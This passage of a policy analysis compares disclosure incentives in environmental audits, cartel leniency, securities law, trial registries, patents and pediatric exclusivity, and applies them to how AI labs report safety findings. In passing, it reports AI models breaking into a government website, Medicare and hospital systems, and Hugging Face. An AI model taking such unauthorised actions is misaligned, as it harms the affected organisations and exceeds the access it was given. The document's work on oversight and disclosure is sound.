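*Corporate self policing and the environment* reached the opposite conclusion. It compared 551 companies that disclosed violations between 1998 and 2000 with 551 that regulators had caught, and found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. But inspections are one of the main ways companies get caught, so using caught companies as the comparison group would tend to hide any effect of inspections on disclosure. This makes Short and Toffel's result more convincing, but not conclusive.

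Very few facilities disclose their own violations. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, checked about 631,000 facilities that handled hazardous waste against the EPA's 2001 list of facilities that had disclosed violations, and found 325 on the list. Inspectors visited only 3 percent of the facilities that year, yet they found violations at about 20 times as many facilities as had disclosed any. Nearly 90 percent had gone five years without an inspection, so most had little reason to expect a fine.

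AI labs are closer to those 90 percent than to a factory with regular inspections, since no US agency routinely searches their logs.

### What firms did after disclosing

A firm that reports its own violations may have started to police itself properly, or it may be trying to get regulators to leave it alone. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tried to find out which. They matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with about 19,000 that had not. Matched facilities were in the same industry and had identical records of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. The study compared how many accidental releases of toxic chemicals each group had in later years.

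After disclosing, facilities had 20 percent fewer accidental releases than expected from the comparison group, or about 0.35 fewer a year from an average of 1.7. Regulators also inspected them 17 percent less often. Both changes came from facilities with clean recent records, which had 23 percent fewer releases and 23 percent fewer inspections. Facilities with recent violations showed no clear change in either.

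The published version, by Toffel and Short (2011), adds that disclosers later complied better with regulations. Compliance is harder to measure than releases, because inspectors find fewer violations when they visit less often, even if compliance hasn't changed.

These results do not establish that the audit policy made anyone safer. A company that has just hired a more careful manager may start disclosing violations and also have fewer accidents, and matching on past inspections can't rule that out. Facilities also report their own accidental releases, so some of the improvement could come from changes in reporting. For releases, the contrast between good and bad facilities is fairly weak. If there were no real difference, one at least that large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time.

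Stafford found a more worrying pattern for hazardous waste. Facilities that disclosed violations in 2001 were less likely to be inspected in 2002, but those with poor records benefited more from disclosing than those with good ones. If that is right, a badly run facility could disclose a minor violation to delay an inspection. The regulators in Toffel and Short's study were harder to mislead. The two studies cover different laws, and Stafford had only one year of disclosures, so it is unclear which pattern is more typical.

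A later study by Short and Toffel found that regulators' surveillance did more than explicit threats to make firms keep their promises to police themselves, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*. If an AI regulator rewarded disclosure by checking a lab less often, it would give up what made the lab's promises believable, so a smaller fine would be a safer reward.

### State privilege and immunity laws

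In the early 1990s, some companies reported pollution that regulators might never have detected and received large fines for it. The best-known case involved the brewer Coors in Colorado. Many states responded with laws that went further than the EPA's policy. Privilege laws kept companies' audit reports out of court, and immunity laws waived state penalties for violations that a company found through an audit and disclosed. The EPA called such laws "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to take back regulatory powers from states that adopted them.

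Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, followed about 9,500 large hazardous waste facilities from 1992 to 2001, by which time half the states had some policy of this kind. After allowing for lasting differences between states, Stafford estimated that facilities were less likely to be inspected in states with a privilege law and more likely in states with an immunity law. Nearly every state with an immunity law also had a privilege law, and in those states the two effects roughly cancelled out. The largest drop in the chance of inspection, about three times the drop for privilege laws, was in states that offered lower penalties for self-disclosure without generally requiring an audit.

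Stafford suggests that states may have used these last policies as a substitute for inspections. Legislatures that passed friendlier laws may also have cut inspectors' budgets at about the same time. Either would weaken the threat of inspection that makes disclosure worthwhile.

In the 2007 study, state immunity significantly predicted whether a facility disclosed. There is much less evidence on whether privilege made companies audit more often or write more candidly. Companies do not have to tell the EPA that they have an audit program, so researchers have no complete list of companies with one. The lack of evidence on candor is a serious gap because candor is the benefit that supporters of privilege promise.

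### Leniency for cartels

A cartel is a group of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. Since 1993, the US Justice Department has promised not to prosecute the first member to confess, if no investigation has begun and the firm meets certain other conditions. The promise also covers the firm's executives if they cooperate. The other firms can face heavy fines and their executives can face prison, so each firm has to worry that another will confess first.

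An older policy from 1978 left more to prosecutors' discretion and attracted about one application a year. After the department made leniency automatic, it received about one a month. The increase suggests that firms need to know in advance what they will get, although penalties for price fixing were also becoming tougher in the 1990s.

Leniency is hard to study because nobody can count the cartels that were never caught. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), Nathan Miller instead inferred leniency's effects from changes in the number of cartels discovered, using 20 years of US cases. If leniency makes cartels easier to detect, discoveries should jump when the policy begins, as existing cartels collapse. If it also deters new ones, discoveries should later fall below their old level because fewer cartels are left to find. Miller found both the jump and the fall. The estimates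 implied that the detection rate rose by about 60 percent and the rate at which firms formed cartels fell by about 60 percent.

The later fall has other possible explanations. Surviving cartels may have become better at hiding, and prosecutors were turning from local bid-rigging to international cases, which are larger and take longer. The policy also applied to the whole country at once, so Miller had no unaffected firms to compare against.

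In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Bigoni, Fridolfsson, Le Coq and Spagnolo had laboratory participants set prices in a repeated market game, in which they could agree with a rival to keep prices high. Leniency, meaning a reduced fine for the first person to report, deterred more cartels than fines alone, but it also made the surviving cartels more stable. Prices fell only when the first person to report received a reward. Real executives have more at stake than the participants did, and they can destroy evidence, which the participants could not.

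Leniency later seemed to become somewhat less attractive to firms. Applications fell by more than half between 2015 and 2020 in the countries the OECD tracks. Some competition lawyers blame private damages claims. A 2014 EU directive made it easier for a cartel's victims to sue. It bars them from obtaining the confession itself, but the firm that confessed still owes its own customers for what it overcharged them. Confessing to the regulator can therefore lead to years of lawsuits. The timing fits this explanation, but cartels may also have become rarer, and regulators may have opened fewer investigations of their own, which would make firms less afraid of getting caught. The pandemic also disrupted 2020.

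In the United States, cartel victims can normally collect three times their losses from any member of the cartel. As a compromise, a 2004 law lets a firm that has won leniency pay only the actual losses on its own sales if it helps the plaintiffs with their case. An AI law could similarly spare a lab punitive damages, but not compensation, if the lab disclosed an incident and gave its logs to the people injured. Victims might do better than under use protection because they would keep their claim and also get evidence.

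The main problem with applying leniency to AI is that a lab is often the only company that knows what its model did, whereas several firms know about a cartel and any of them can report the others. The faulty test that sent models from four labs into real companies' systems was an exception, and a reward for the first lab to report it might have worked. When only one lab knows, its employees could report what happened if the law rewarded them for doing so.

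Labs can already seek a different kind of leniency. In March 2026, the Justice Department issued its first department-wide leniency policy for companies that disclose their own crimes, covering nearly all criminal cases except antitrust, according to McDermott's *DOJ or OIG?*. The policy is of limited use for most of the year's AI incidents, because a break-in that no human intended may not be a crime under current law.

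### Forecasts to investors

The programs for polluters and cartels protect firms that confess to the government. Securities law provides the closest test of protecting what a company tells the public. In the early 1990s, US companies complained that shareholders sued them whenever a forecast proved too optimistic and the share price fell. Congress responded in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 with a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, such as forecasts of sales or earnings.

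A company is protected if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even without warnings, plaintiffs lose unless they show that whoever made the statement knew it was false. The safe harbor applies only to private lawsuits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can still punish a misleading forecast. The EPA's policy, in contrast, protects companies from the regulator but not from private plaintiffs.

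In *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (2001), Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson studied just over 500 companies in computer hardware, software and pharmaceuticals, industries where securities lawsuits were common. After the reform became law, more of the companies issued forecasts, and the average number of forecasts per company rose. The increase was larger among companies that had faced a higher risk of being sued, as one would expect if the law caused it. The researchers found no sign that the forecasts had become less accurate.

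The law covered public companies nationwide, so there was no unprotected group to compare them with. These were also boom years for technology shares, when companies had good news to predict and investors were eager to hear it. The companies most exposed to lawsuits tended to have volatile share prices, and they may have had other reasons to say more.

Plaintiffs also got around the law at first by suing in state courts, where the safe harbor did not clearly apply. Companies told Congress that this discouraged them from making forecasts, and in 1998 Congress moved most large securities class actions to federal court. A federal shield for AI labs would have the same weakness if it did not cover state lawsuits.

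Later research makes the benefit look less certain. In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (2009), Rogers and Van Buskirk studied companies that shareholders had sued over their disclosures after the safe harbor took effect. These companies later disclosed less, so the law had not removed the fear of being sued. However, companies are often sued after a bad year, and a company in trouble may want to make fewer predictions anyway.

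Fear of lawsuits can also make companies disclose more. Douglas Skinner argued in 1994 that managers announce bad earnings early because shareholders who buy while the company stays silent can sue once the news comes out. Two later studies used changes in the law that affected some companies but not others, and reached opposite results. Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018) found that companies issued more forecasts after their states made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on the company's behalf. Houston, Lin, Liu and Wei (2019) found that companies issued fewer forecasts when shareholder class actions became harder to bring. The type of lawsuit may explain the difference, since investors misled by silence are more likely to bring a class action.

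The same could happen with AI. A lab that knows its model has entered a hospital's systems has a legal reason to warn the hospital quickly, because the damages may grow with each day of delay. Protecting the lab even if it warned the hospital late would weaken that reason, but protection that expired a few days after the lab discovered the incident would preserve it.

Forecasts also differ from most safety findings. Investors and analysts want them, and a company often gains from providing them, so the safe harbor removed an obstacle for many companies that already wanted to publish them. It does not protect statements about what has already happened. The closest AI equivalent is a lab's prediction about its next model, for example that the model may be able to help someone build a weapon. The securities evidence gives some support for protecting such predictions when they are honest, but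 much less for protecting a report that a model has already broken into somebody's network.

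## Drug trial registries

A drug company that dislikes a trial's result faces much the same choice about publishing as an AI lab whose model fails a safety test. To sell a new drug in the United States, the company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, including the failures. But doctors learn about drugs mostly from medical journals, and for a long time companies could choose which trials to publish there.

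Erick Turner and colleagues compared FDA records with journal articles for 12 antidepressants in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008). The FDA had judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. The other 36 had negative or questionable results, and journals published only 14 of them, according to NEJM Clinician. Eleven of those 14 articles presented the result as positive. The published record therefore showed 48 apparent successes in 51 trials, rather than 38 in 74. The articles also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did.

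The FDA had the full record all along, so reporting to a regulator was not enough to inform the people who prescribed the drugs.

### Registration and results reporting

Registration means declaring a trial in a public database before anyone knows its result. The entry describes the treatment, the patients and the primary outcome, the measurement that will decide whether the trial succeeded. Results reporting comes after the trial ends. Under current US rules, a sponsor (the company, university or agency responsible for a trial) must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. It must post summary results within 12 months of the last measurement of the primary outcome, as *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains.

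Registration lets outsiders know that a result should exist, which they can't know in Dye's economic model, though it doesn't reveal the result. Registration also makes it easier to catch a sponsor that changes its plan after seeing the data.

In a follow-up to the 2008 study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) describe two failed trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine that were published only as a single pooled analysis. The article handled patient dropouts with a different method from the one planned, which made the combined result statistically significant. It reported the individual failures on the fifth page of the results. Both trials were in the registry, which gave a careful reader a way to find the switch but did not prevent it.

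### From a weak duty to daily fines

A 1997 US law required sponsors to list trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases in a public registry but set no penalty for failing to. The registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and few sponsors used it at first.

In 2004, a committee of editors from leading medical journals announced that their journals would publish only registered trials. From 2005, sponsors had to register trials before enrolling patients, according to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*. Registrations rose by 73 percent within five months that year. The law had not changed, and attitudes rarely shift that fast, so the journals' rule is the most likely cause.

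The journals' registration rule worked because sponsors had to decide whether to register a trial before they knew whether it would succeed, and if they didn't register, they risked being unable to publish a success. But the journals did not require sponsors to report results. Turner and colleagues also note that many journals that officially support the rule still publish trials registered late or not at all.

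In 2007, Congress required sponsors to register many more trials and to post results, at first mainly for products the FDA had already approved. Sponsors and researchers disagreed for years about which trials the law covered. A detailed rule that took effect in January 2017 settled most of these disputes and extended the results requirement to unapproved products. Foley's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's guide, stresses that sponsors must post negative results as well as positive ones. The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day a result is late, so a single trial a year overdue could cost over $3.6 million.

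### How many sponsors comply

In 2015, before the detailed rule, Anderson and colleagues checked whether trial sponsors had reported their results. They used the registry's public fields to identify trials that the law very probably covered. Companies met the reporting deadline for 17 percent of their trials and the National Institutes of Health for 8.1 percent, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Few trial sponsors meet data reporting deadlines* (2015).

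In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre argue that the earlier audit unavoidably included some trials that the law did not cover. They downloaded the whole registry, applied the 2017 criteria to more than 316,000 entries and dropped doubtful cases, which left 4,209 trials with results due by September 2019. The FDA and an independent tracker have since published newer estimates.

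| Estimate | Results posted on time | Results posted at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, 2015 | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| DeVito and colleagues, 2020 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| FDA, 2026 | not given | 70.4% |
| Independent tracker, 2026 | not given | 78.5% |

The rise since 2019 may partly be due to sponsors having had more time to post late results, so it does not prove that they have become more diligent. The trials had been overdue for less than two years when DeVito and colleagues counted them. In that study, the share posted on time had stopped rising by July 2018.

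The FDA has enforced the law very lightly. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* table of formal notices lists no penalties. The agency refused a campaign group's petition to impose fines but agreed to publish its preliminary notices, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. Turner and colleagues estimate that the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines by 2022.

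On 30 March 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results. In October it sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, as Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*. By early November it had still not fined anyone, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*.

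One reason for the caution is that the FDA must often search confidential files to establish whether the law covers a trial. Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* that the law covers fewer than 15 percent of the studies registered as starting from 2017 to early 2023. They also call the FDA's stepwise notices "very effective" for the trials that receive them. Califf had recently led the agency, so he was partly judging his own work. The FDA issued 240 notices in 13 years, so most late sponsors did not receive one.

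Europe offers some evidence that reminders help. In May 2026, an academic study found that half of European drug trials were violating a new transparency law. The European Medicines Agency responded with several measures, including optional email reminders and regular figures on missing results. By November, it reported that results were missing for fewer than 10 percent of trials that were due to report (Bruckner 2026, *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*). The two figures may not be comparable, because a trial can also violate the law by reporting late or incompletely. Regulators also do not appear to check whether sponsors' documents contain everything the law requires.

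### Concealment or disorganization

Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time of the reminders, accused companies of suppressing unfavorable results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers who advise sponsors, blame missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible. Other lawyers told Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, that some researchers don't know they have to report results. A survey published in 2018, cited in *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, supports this claim. It found that only 35 percent of academic organizations had a policy on reporting results.

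The compliance data mostly suggest that sponsors miss reporting deadlines because they are disorganized rather than because they are hiding results. US government agencies had the worst record, posting 31.4 percent of results on time, and they have little commercial reason to hide a failed drug. Sponsors with the most trials were far more likely to comply than those with the fewest. But DeVito and colleagues found that overdue results were more likely to stay missing if a company had sponsored the trial, so some companies may have had results they wanted to hide.

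A handful of wealthy companies would account for most entries in an AI registry, and they have few of the excuses a small university hospital has for not reporting results. A missing result would therefore be a stronger sign of concealment than it is in medicine.

### Effects on what doctors can read

In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared the results of 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, when registration had become normal.

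If registration caused this, researchers had previously been choosing whichever outcome looked best. But over the same period, ordinary care for heart disease improved, so it was harder for a new treatment to beat, and other standards for reporting trials became stricter. Kaplan and Irvin's study can't separate these explanations because nearly everyone started registering trials at about the same time.

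The 2022 antidepressant study avoids part of this difficulty by comparing published articles with the FDA's assessments of the same trials. It covered 30 trials of four newer drugs, of which the FDA judged 15 positive. Companies accurately published 7 of the other 15, or 47 percent, compared with 11 percent for the older drugs. Published articles exaggerated the newer drugs' benefits half as much as they had the older drugs'.

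In that study's list of trials, eight of the 15 failures have a registry number. Six of these appeared accurately in journals, and the other two were the desvenlafaxine trials in the pooled analysis. Only one of the seven failures without a registry number was published. This is what one would expect if registration makes failures harder to hide. But five of the seven tested the same drug, vilazodone, so a single company's decisions could explain most of the pattern. Turner and colleagues also point out that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced the improvement without any new rules.

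Trials that support a successful application to the FDA have the best record of reporting results. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials* compared trials behind approvals of neuropsychiatric drugs before and after the 2007 law applied. The share with results in the registry rose from 10 percent to 100 percent. Before the law, 17 of 29 unsuccessful trials were unpublished or had misleading articles, compared with 1 of 6 afterwards. Six trials is a small sample, and companies and regulators tend to classify trials as important to an approval after seeing that they succeeded. Still, sponsors complied fully when they wanted something from the regulator and the regulator already knew about the trial.

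### Whether this was a bargain

In return for registering trials and posting results, sponsors gained access to the journals that influence doctors and to the market that the FDA controls. They received no legal protection, so a patient who sues over a drug's side effects can use a posted result like any other document.

The journals' rule still resembles a disclosure bargain, because publication is commercially valuable and sponsors could publish only if they registered their trials. But the journals only attached a condition to something sponsors already had, and the public gave up nothing. With a liability shield, by contrast, injured people lose a claim or some of their evidence. Drug law does contain a true bargain, in which companies get extra market exclusivity for testing their drugs in children, but it is separate from the registry.

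The 2007 law is simply a mandate. Compliance was patchy before the FDA began sending reminders, but this is weak evidence against mandates in general because the agency hardly enforced the law. It suggests that the threat of a large fine achieves little if sponsors never see anyone pay one.

Drug registries therefore can't show whether protection would lead labs to publish findings they would otherwise withhold. They do suggest that a good time to offer it is before a test, when neither a drug sponsor nor an AI lab knows whether the result will be embarrassing. A promise to publish is easier to make then than after a failure. A government could offer a lab use protection for a test result on condition that the lab registered the test beforehand, and withdraw the protection if the lab didn't publish the result.

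### A registry of AI evaluations

Researchers have already proposed parts of a registry for AI. *Reproducibility* (2025) recommends that AI journals and conferences require preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their predictions and methods before an experiment. This proposal is the closest to the medical journals' rule, and the journals, conferences and their reviewers would have to agree to it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting template, includes a question on whether developers published a timestamped plan before building their evaluation. Both proposals are mainly meant to make research more reliable. To expose withheld results, a registry would also need deadlines and someone to check that they are met.

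Human uplift studies would be the easiest to register. They compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without a model's help, so they closely resemble drug trials. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, already directs researchers to trial registries and clinical guidelines for such studies.

A lab could also register the standard tests that it runs on each new model, such as tests of hacking ability. An entry would need to specify:

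- the model, or the kind of future model, that the lab will test
- the tools the model can use and the number of attempts it gets
- how the lab will score the answers, and what score would count as dangerous
- the date by which the lab will publish the result

Red-teaming is harder to plan because attackers follow up whatever weakness they find, but a lab could still register the team's goals and hours. Nobody can register an incident in advance, so a registry would not have revealed the Medicare intrusion, even if OpenAI had registered the task that led to it.

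AI journals and conferences have less power over labs than medical journals have over drug companies, because labs can publish safety results on their own websites. No US agency has to approve a model before release, either. Outside testers such as METR and Irregular could agree to run only registered tests, and governments could refuse to buy models from labs that don't register theirs. But a lab could respond to a strict tester by hiring a lenient one or testing in-house. The medical journals avoided this problem by acting together, which left trial sponsors with few other prestigious places to publish.

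Finding overdue results would take little effort. The Bennett Institute's Oxford website *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?* lists each overdue trial with its sponsor and the number of days it is late. It uses the registry's public data and needs no help from the FDA. An AI registry could support a similar list if labs stated in each entry that the duty to publish applied. Regulators would then not have to search confidential files, as the FDA does.

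Tests that a lab never registered would be much harder to find. The FDA knows about unregistered trials of new drugs because companies send it their plans before starting, but no US regulator receives such plans from AI labs. Employees and auditors who check a lab's logs could expose some unregistered tests, just as they could expose unreported incidents.

Publishing a full plan could also cause harm. Other developers could train their models on the test questions, and rivals might learn that a lab was about to finish a powerful model. To prevent this, a lab could file a sealed, timestamped plan and make only the topic and due date public until it published the result. Even the topic might reveal sensitive information, so the most sensitive tests may need a confidential registry that only a regulator can read.

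### Cheap tests and changing models

A large drug trial can take years and cost millions of dollars, so a sponsor can't easily run it in secret and register it afterwards. An AI lab can finish many evaluations in an hour, so it could run them privately and then register only the ones its model passed.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that cheap experiments need preregistration more than expensive ones, because cost no longer discourages researchers from trying variations until one works. It is responding to critics who argued that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of registering it. Suppose a model is dangerous, but any single version of a test has a 10 percent chance of missing the danger. If a lab runs ten versions whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes the model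 look safe is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Committing to one version in advance keeps the chance at 10 percent. This argument leaves open how to stop a lab from looking at the result before it registers.

One way is to register the test before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried this in a study of p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives a desired result. After testing 14 existing models, the researchers registered their method on 25 March 2026, along with rules for which future models would count. They then applied the method to six models released later, treating the first as the main test and the others as follow-ups. They could not have tuned the method to these models, because nobody outside the companies could use them yet. A lab has access to its own models much earlier, so it would have to register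 before training finished.

Labs also keep changing their models. A lab whose model fails a test should retrain the model and test it again. But if the lab publishes only the final pass, outsiders can't tell how many attempts it made, or whether it removed the danger or just taught the model to pass. Registering every run would not help much, because the billions of training and evaluation runs at a company like OpenAI would bury the important ones. A lab could instead register each testing method once, apply it to every model it released or used widely inside the company, and report how many earlier versions had failed. It could leave other development tests out of the registry unless it later cited them as evidence of safety.

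Plans would change too. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of how researchers compare models, logged 147 amendments to its own plan and halted four defective launches. An AI registry would have to allow such amendments and show when the lab made each one and whether it had seen any results by then.

A compulsory registry might also make labs test less, as Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts when publication is mandatory. Drug companies can't avoid testing because they need trials to win approval, but US law requires few specific safety tests from AI labs. A registry would therefore work best for tests that a regulator, buyer or insurer already requires.

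## Patents, data exclusivity and regulatory credits

Drug companies that registered their trials got no new rights in return. Patent law and several safety laws, by contrast, reward disclosure with either a period of exclusive rights or easier treatment from a regulator. These laws have led companies to disclose a lot of information, including bad news about their products, but mostly where the companies needed a government's permission to sell something. US AI labs generally don't need such permission.

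### The patent exchange

A US patent gives its owner exclusive rights to an invention, usually until 20 years after the application date. In return, the owner must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person in the field to make and use it.

Legal scholars have long doubted that anyone learns much from these descriptions. They argue that patents are full of legal jargon, and that engineers avoid reading them because a company that knowingly infringes a patent can owe higher damages. To test this, Lisa Larrimore Ouellette surveyed 211 nanotechnology researchers for *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?* (2012) and summarized the results for IPWatchdog (2013). She found that 64 percent had read patents, and 60 percent of those looking for scientific information found something useful. Only three researchers seemed to avoid patents for legal reasons, though people with that worry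 may not admit it. But only 38 percent of those who had read patents thought they could reproduce what the patents described.

Better evidence that patents spread knowledge comes from the years before the internet, when most Americans lived far from a full collection of patents. From 1975 to 1997, the patent office gave collections to existing libraries across the country. Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, compared the areas around these libraries with those around similar libraries in the same states that held other government documents. Patenting rose by 8 to 20 percent within 15 miles of a new collection, and the effect was much weaker beyond 50 miles. The effect was strongest in chemistry, where patents tend to give specific, usable details, and it came mainly from patents containing technical words that were new to the area. Libraries had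 to apply for the collections, and some may have done so because they expected local inventors to need them, but patenting in the two groups of areas had been similar beforehand.

A 1999 change in US patent law provides a second test. The United States used to keep patent applications secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. The new law made most applications public after 18 months. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the change, arguing that it would harm inventors. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) compared about 316,000 US applications with European applications for the same inventions, which Europe had always published at 18 months. After the change, later patents cited the US versions 14.7 percent more often and began citing them sooner. Fewer pairs of patents were nearly identical, which suggests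 that inventors wasted less effort repeating others' work. Companies whose applications came out much earlier than before spent more on research.

The two studies used different methods, and both found that access to technical information helps other inventors, though citations are an imperfect measure of learning. This supports publishing evaluation methods. It supports a disclosure bargain less strongly, because neither study shows that inventors would have kept their inventions secret without a patent. Many critics of the patent system think most patented inventions would have become public anyway, for instance when a competitor bought the product and took it apart.

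### Vague patents

A company that must publish to get a patent still has a reason to reveal as little as it can. Bowen, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Patent Disclosure and Reliance on External Financing*, measured this by having an AI model rewrite patent summaries as simply as possible. They treated the difference in readability between the original and the rewrite as a sign of deliberate obscurity. One of their examples is an IBM patent on automatic email replies, whose summary is far more complicated than the idea.

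By this measure, obscurity has increased sharply over the past 15 years. Other companies cite obscure patents less often, and their owners are less likely to end up in court over infringement. The 1999 law seems to have made the problem worse. Patents from the companies most exposed to early publication became more obscure after it took effect, so the public got the information sooner but in a less useful form. The study covers only the summaries, and a hard-to-read summary may just be badly written. But bad writing alone would not explain why the change was smaller among companies that used patents as collateral for loans, which had a reason to let a bank understand what they owned.

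Patent examiners are supposed to reject inadequate descriptions, but some are more lenient than others, and applicants can't choose their examiner. Dyer, Glaeser and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Patent Disclosure Quality on Innovation*, found that patents from lenient examiners disclosed less and led to less innovation by others. Ouellette and Reinecke (2026), in *Examining Patent Disclosures*, conclude that examiners and courts focus on whether an invention is new and largely overlook whether anyone could use the description or should believe it. Examiners have little time, limited training and weak incentives to check.

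A lab that had to publish safety findings to earn a benefit could write them vaguely. For example, it could describe the attack on Hugging Face by saying that a model "exhibited unexpected network behavior during evaluation", which would be true but useless to another lab. Whoever grants the benefit would need enough time to read the reports and the expertise to reject vague ones.

### Why patents suit safety findings badly

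A patent covers an invention, and most safety findings are not inventions. Nobody can patent the fact that a model broke into a government website. A new way of testing for such behavior is more likely to qualify for one, but US courts have rejected many software patents as claims on abstract ideas since the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank*.

Patents are also slow to make findings public. An application stays secret for 18 months unless the applicant asks for earlier publication, and fewer than 1 percent of applicants do. By the time the application is published, a lab may have replaced the model that the test was for.

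Secrecy is often worth more to a lab than a patent, because a patent owner has to detect infringement before enforcing the patent. Labs run safety tests on their own computers, so a rival could copy a published test without the owner knowing. The 1999 law let US inventors keep their applications secret until the patent was granted if they gave up foreign protection. Hegde and colleagues used the share of applicants who chose this option to measure how much a field values secrecy, and found that earlier publication increased citations most in the fields with the highest shares. Others may therefore learn most from the information that companies most want to hide.

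Exclusive rights can also delay the use of a safeguard that works. SawStop makes table saws that stop the blade almost instantly when it touches a finger. In 2017 it won a patent ruling from a US trade agency that kept a competing Bosch saw out of the country. Anyone who would have bought the Bosch saw had to pay for a SawStop or use a saw without the protection. But large toolmakers had declined to license the technology years earlier, so without patents perhaps nobody would have put it on the market. Labs have less need for this incentive because they already develop filters and tests for their own use.

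### Testing drugs in children

A government can also grant exclusivity in return for data about a product that already exists. In the 1990s, only about a quarter of drugs on the US market had enough data on children for doctors to know what dose was safe and whether the drug worked. The FDA encouraged companies to run studies in 1994 and got very few. In 1997 Congress offered a reward. If a company completes the pediatric studies the FDA requests, generic competitors have to wait another six months to sell the drug.

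Under the statute, *Pediatric studies of drugs* in the U.S. Code (2011), the FDA checks only whether the studies fairly respond to its request, follow accepted scientific principles and meet its reporting rules. A company therefore earns the same six months of exclusivity whether its studies show that the drug works in children or that it fails.

Companies ran the studies, and many of the results were unfavorable. According to a review described in the trade magazine U.S. Pharmacist, 189 drugs earned the extension from 1998 through 2012, and 173 of them got new information about children on their labels. For 78, the studies had not established that the drug worked in children. The reward seems to have caused much of this research, since the FDA's earlier appeal had failed, but the agency also gained the power to require some pediatric studies during those years.

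This is some of the best evidence for a disclosure bargain. Companies paid for studies they had mostly chosen not to run, and handed over the failures along with the successes. A company had to agree to the FDA's request before it knew the results, and had to submit them to get the reward.

The reward for running pediatric studies was often far larger than their cost. *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (Li, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2007) estimated costs and returns for nine drugs. The median gain after study costs was $134 million, and results ranged from a loss of $8.9 million to a gain of $507.9 million. Five of the nine drugs had annual sales above $1 billion, compared with 22 percent of all drugs studied under the program in those years, so the typical gain across the program was probably smaller.

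More recent figures are similar. *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* (Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues, 2024) looked at four cancer drugs and put the average cost of the studies at $39 million and the average revenue from the extension at $309 million. Some of that revenue would have gone to making and selling the drugs, so the profit was lower.

The gap arises because the extension covers all sales of the drug, including sales to adults. A company therefore earns most for testing its best-selling drug, even if few children need it. Patients and insurers fund the reward because they wait longer for cheap generics. The systematic review *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?* cites a study that projected that six more months of exclusivity for three classes of drugs would cost Medicaid, the US health program for people on low incomes,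 $430 million nationally. Researchers quoted by RAPS, a professional society for people in drug regulation, suggested paying a fixed sum for each completed study instead. A government that rewarded labs in proportion to their sales would have the same problem, and would pay the largest labs the most for tests that cost them little.

### What reached doctors

The 1997 reward required companies to report to the FDA, and many of them did not go on to publish their results in journals. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues traced 253 studies that companies carried out under the program between 1998 and 2004. Journals had published only 113 of them, or 45 percent, according to FDAnews' *Not All Pediatric Trial Results Published Despite Federal Program*. Duke Health's *Study Finds Safety Test Results on Children's Drugs Not Always Reaching Physicians* (2006) adds that 54 percent of studies with a favorable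 result had appeared in journals, compared with 36 percent of unfavorable ones. One hundred of the studies led to important changes in the label's information on dosing, safety or effectiveness in children, but only 37 of those had been published.

The label changes were public, but Benjamin pointed out that doctors had to know what to look for and where. One study had found that children in intensive care were more likely to die when sedated with the anesthetic propofol than with standard sedatives. A doctor who learned about drugs from journals could easily have missed such a warning.

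Congress tightened the terms in 2007. The FDA now has to publish its medical, statistical and pharmacological reviews of the studies within 210 days of receiving a company's report. It must also order the company to put the results on the label, even if they are negative or inconclusive. When a study leads to a label change, the company has to send the new information to doctors at least once a year.

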